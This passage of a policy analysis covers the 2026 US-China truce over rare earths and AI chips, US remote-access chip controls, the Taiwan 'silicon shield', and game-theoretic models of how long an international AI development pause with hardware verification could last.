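The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but around Xi's visit to Washington in September the two governments agreed to extend it by two months. China carried this out on 9 November by extending the pause on its October 2025 controls until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). On 24 November it also extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the ban is suspended but not repealed. Exporters still need licences, and China still forbids sales to American military users.

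Between those two extensions, the United States tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, which let them use Nvidia chips they could not buy. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. That limit equals the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit can apply to several linked centres together. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

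The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American companies. It repeals a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that no administration enforced. Direct sales to China still require individual licences, but Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping even licensed H200s there, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).

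China's commerce ministry called the rule a departure from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China still extended the minerals pause a week later. But at the end of November, days after the United States announced a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, China imposed new export controls on some advanced robots. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Washington warned it might double the tariff if talks collapsed. The truce still stood in early December, and WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami that month.

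### Hostages, or time to build a bypass

The truce may have held because each government could cut off supplies the other needed. The best evidence for this is October 2025, when both sides made severe threats and withdrew them within weeks. November 2026 fits this explanation less well. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The new rule threatened much of that computing power. China could have retaliated just by letting the gallium pause expire, but it didn't.

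The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives some reasons for China's restraint. A researcher at the commerce ministry said that China was being patient while it waited to see what the United States would do, and Xi wants calm before a party congress in 2027. China may also have planned the extension before the chip rule appeared. So although its restraint suggests that China won't answer every American step with an equal one, it doesn't prove that the threat to withhold minerals had lost its force.

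Both governments were also trying to depend less on each other. Trump signed mineral agreements with Australia and several Asian countries, although Semafor expected the new supplies to take years to arrive. In ChinaTalk's *Economic Security Megapod*, Jahara Matisek, an American air force officer, divides the supply chain into five stages: mining the ore, crushing and milling it, separating and refining it, turning it into usable metal, and making alloys and finished products. A new mine in Australia is of limited use if the ore still has to go to China for refining. The podcast's guests compared spare capacity to insurance, because somebody must pay to keep factories and workers ready for an emergency that may never come. They doubted that the United States could do this without allies.

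China could bypass the chokepoint by developing its own chip industry. A column in the Hindustan Times argues that American officials were sensible to let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, because this drew business away from Chinese chip factories and might have let the United States see what the renters were doing. If the column is right, the November rule will slow Chinese AI now but speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Mint's *Hormuz is just one of many chokepoints* argues more generally that overusing a chokepoint drives other countries to depend on it less, and adds that nobody knows how much use is too much.

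Each country can hold the other's supplies hostage while building a bypass around the other's chokepoint. If the bypass has a known completion date, a closure may come sooner. If the date is uncertain, the bypass only adds a chance, in each period, that the arrangement will end. Both sides keep supplies open as long as that chance is below 63 percent, as in the Hormuz example with a prompt reply. Two governments could honour a truce for years while both worked to make it unnecessary. One year is too short to show which motive mattered more, because neither country could have finished its bypass in that time.

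### Whether chokepoints make anyone safer

In late 2026 Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan argued in Foreign Affairs that governments were making themselves less secure by acquiring chokepoints. Farrell summarizes the article in a Programmable Mutter newsletter post, *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*. He writes that officials focus on their own leverage and other countries' leverage over them, and neglect what happens when many countries build up leverage at once. Each new control frightens another government into preparing its own, which is Jervis's security dilemma applied to trade.

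Farrell's main evidence is that Chinese leaders built up their chokepoints quickly because they believed the United States could threaten China's vital interests and China could not respond. The Chinese institutions that now restrict rare earths closely resemble the American ones that restrict chips. That belief explains the legal restrictions better than it explains China's dominance in refining, which predates the chip controls.

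Farrell also thinks economic weapons are much less precise than officials expect, so they hurt bystanders and invite retaliation. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would stop ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron from selling China an older generation of chipmaking machines. China might respond by withholding rare earths.

Farrell describes the present position as a stalemate in which neither country much wants to move. A defender of deterrence could reasonably call that a success, since in the passage model the ability to reply makes a deliberate closure unattractive. Farrell's objection is stronger when the risk is a mistake. Each government distrusts the other, and both use many small controls, so each has frequent chances to misread a routine measure as the start of a larger one.

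The case for export controls is that advanced AI has military uses and developing it takes thousands of chips at a time, so a government that controls the chips can slow a rival's progress. The November rule's stated aim, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to keep certain foreign actors from using American computing technology against American security and foreign policy. Critics said the H200 sales would help modernize China's armed forces and erode the American lead. Even the Hindustan Times column, which argues against fully exploiting a temporary advantage, grants that the controls have kept the best chips from China fairly successfully.

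Defenders who reason this way may not see the chip trade as a prisoner's dilemma. If keeping chips from China is worth more to the United States than Chinese minerals are, the game is Deadlock, and no promise about rare earths should persuade the United States to sell. The defenders' case depends on the lead being worth having. The controls probably lengthen the arrival lag, which makes China less likely to get a decisive capability first but, for the reason Delaney gave, more likely to try sabotage.

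### Taiwan's chip plants

TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war could stop production for everyone, even if both sides tried to spare the factories, because they need constant power, imported materials and foreign engineers. According to a New Yorker article that Farrell quotes, ASML's machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second, while a continuous stream of hydrogen keeps the tin off the mirrors. An invader who captured a plant intact probably couldn't run it for long without the foreign suppliers.

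Some people hope that this mutual loss protects Taiwan, and call the plants its "silicon shield". In the passage model, if each side gets 3 per period while the plants run and 1 after they stop, destroying them lowers each side's total future payoff by 20. But if the United States shuts China out, destroying the plants would raise China's payoff from 0 to 1 per period, a total gain of 10.

In practice, China still has a good deal to lose if Taiwan's chip plants are destroyed. Chinese companies buy large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan and rent TSMC-made Nvidia chips abroad. The November rule reduces China's stake in the plants, and chip factories now being built in the United States will reduce the American stake. Both governments also care about Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips, so Taiwan's plants would probably affect a decision to go to war only if that decision were otherwise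 close.

### Trading chips for restraint

Chips could also be used to bargain over AI itself. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) wrote *How to Make an AI Deal With China* after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most powerful AI. They argue that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should seek a deal that binds both countries. They also argue that it should be prepared to threaten to restrict trade to get that deal, which they call *trade throttling*.

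The less fair the deal, the larger the threat needed to secure it. Suppose trade is worth 3 per period to China while it flows and 1 if both countries stop it. China would then concede at most 2 per period to keep trade flowing. If an equal pause leaves China 1.5 per period worse off than racing on, the threat is large enough. If the pause also confirms China in second place, and China loses another 1 per period as a result, the total loss is 2.5 and China does better to let trade stop.

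The threat must also be believable. China can reply by withholding its minerals, so the United States would also lose 2 per period if it stopped trade, and it should be willing to do so only if a Chinese pause is worth more than that. Because the threat is meant to make China act, China also needs to know that the pressure will end if it agrees. The United States could offer to lift the chip rule of November 2026 in return for a pause, but Chinese officials already regard that rule as a breach of the last agreement, which makes it harder to assure them.

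A deal would need a way for each country to check on the other. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine the *hardware-enabled guarantee*, a device built into an AI chip that can prove what the chip has done or limit what it will do. A small "guarantee processor" does the checking, and a sealed enclosure disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They consider using these guarantees to preserve a balance of power between states, among other uses.

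Rivals would have good reason to distrust such a device. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a flaw in a physical seal might be even harder to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each chip could carry two guarantee processors, one from each side, and lock itself if their outputs differed. That might raise the extra cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be hard to break.

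They do not think the third idea would work for the guarantee processor. A hidden flaw in its licensing system might let one side shut down the other's chips, and the processor, which is meant to reassure a rival, would then be a new chokepoint.

Inspectors would also have to watch production. If they take apart one finished device in every thousand, the chance of finding at least one of n compromised devices is

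1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That comes to 63 percent for a thousand compromised devices and over 99 percent for five thousand, but only about 10 percent for a hundred. Such sampling would probably expose a plan to train a large model in secret, because that takes many chips. It would be a poor defence against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model. Inspectors would also need to find chips made without the device.

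### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its progress initially comes from the leader's discoveries and it has less to copy as the gap closes. Under an agreement, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and the danger is that one of them advances in secret.

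Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both observe, 3.2 from cheating without being stopped, and 1 from an open race. If monitoring produces on average m discoveries per month while a country is cheating, and the other has w months in which to respond, the cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw). Honouring the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1)/(3.2 − 1) = 0.68, or mw ≥ 0.383.

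So monitoring can deter cheating even if about two attempts in three would succeed. A country caught cheating ends up in an open race, which is much worse for it than the pause. (In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the rival would sabotage the cheat's project instead.)

Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed price of 27 per unit, that limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so the later the follower cheats, the faster it catches up.

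| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Most that either country would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The agreement can therefore last 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last 31.8 months, which is a reason to develop cheap hardware checks early. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible.

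Chip controls could make a pause easier to sustain by slowing China, but harder if they lead China to expect a smaller share of the eventual control over advanced AI. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take an m of about 0.087, more than either country would pay for. Keeping China short of chips would therefore give the United States time to respond. But Gan assumes that each country expects half of the eventual control, despite the follower's lag. If the follower expects 40 percent and nothing else changes, it gains less from the pause and more from cheating, and under the same equations the agreement lasts only about three months. This supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that China would not accept permanent second place, though the model's payoffs are invented.

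Gan also estimates how much a pause would reduce the danger. Gan takes the model's starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the most dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe in the model is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by both reduces it to 27 percent, mainly because a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about a third. A 24-month pause reduces it to 7 percent.

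Those results depend on what Gan calls a "closure" rule. Closure here means the end of the dangerous period, not the closing of a passage. Under *first-arrival closure*, the danger from both countries ends when either one finishes developing AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The first country might, for example, use its system to prevent a disaster in the other. Under *independent closure*, each country's programme remains dangerous until that country finishes. The follower keeps going after the leader has finished, and it learns about safety only half as fast. The chance of catastrophe is then 79 percent, even after a 24-month pause.

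The 79 percent shows that most of the promised safety comes from what happens after the leader arrives. It does not show that a pause would be useless under the second rule, because the 80 percent for an open race assumes the first rule. A country able to end the danger from its rival's AI could probably also dominate that rival, so the more hopeful figure depends on a power that the follower has good reason to fear. An agreement that required the follower to match the leader's safety research would depend less on that power and, in Gan's game, would extend the workable pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months.
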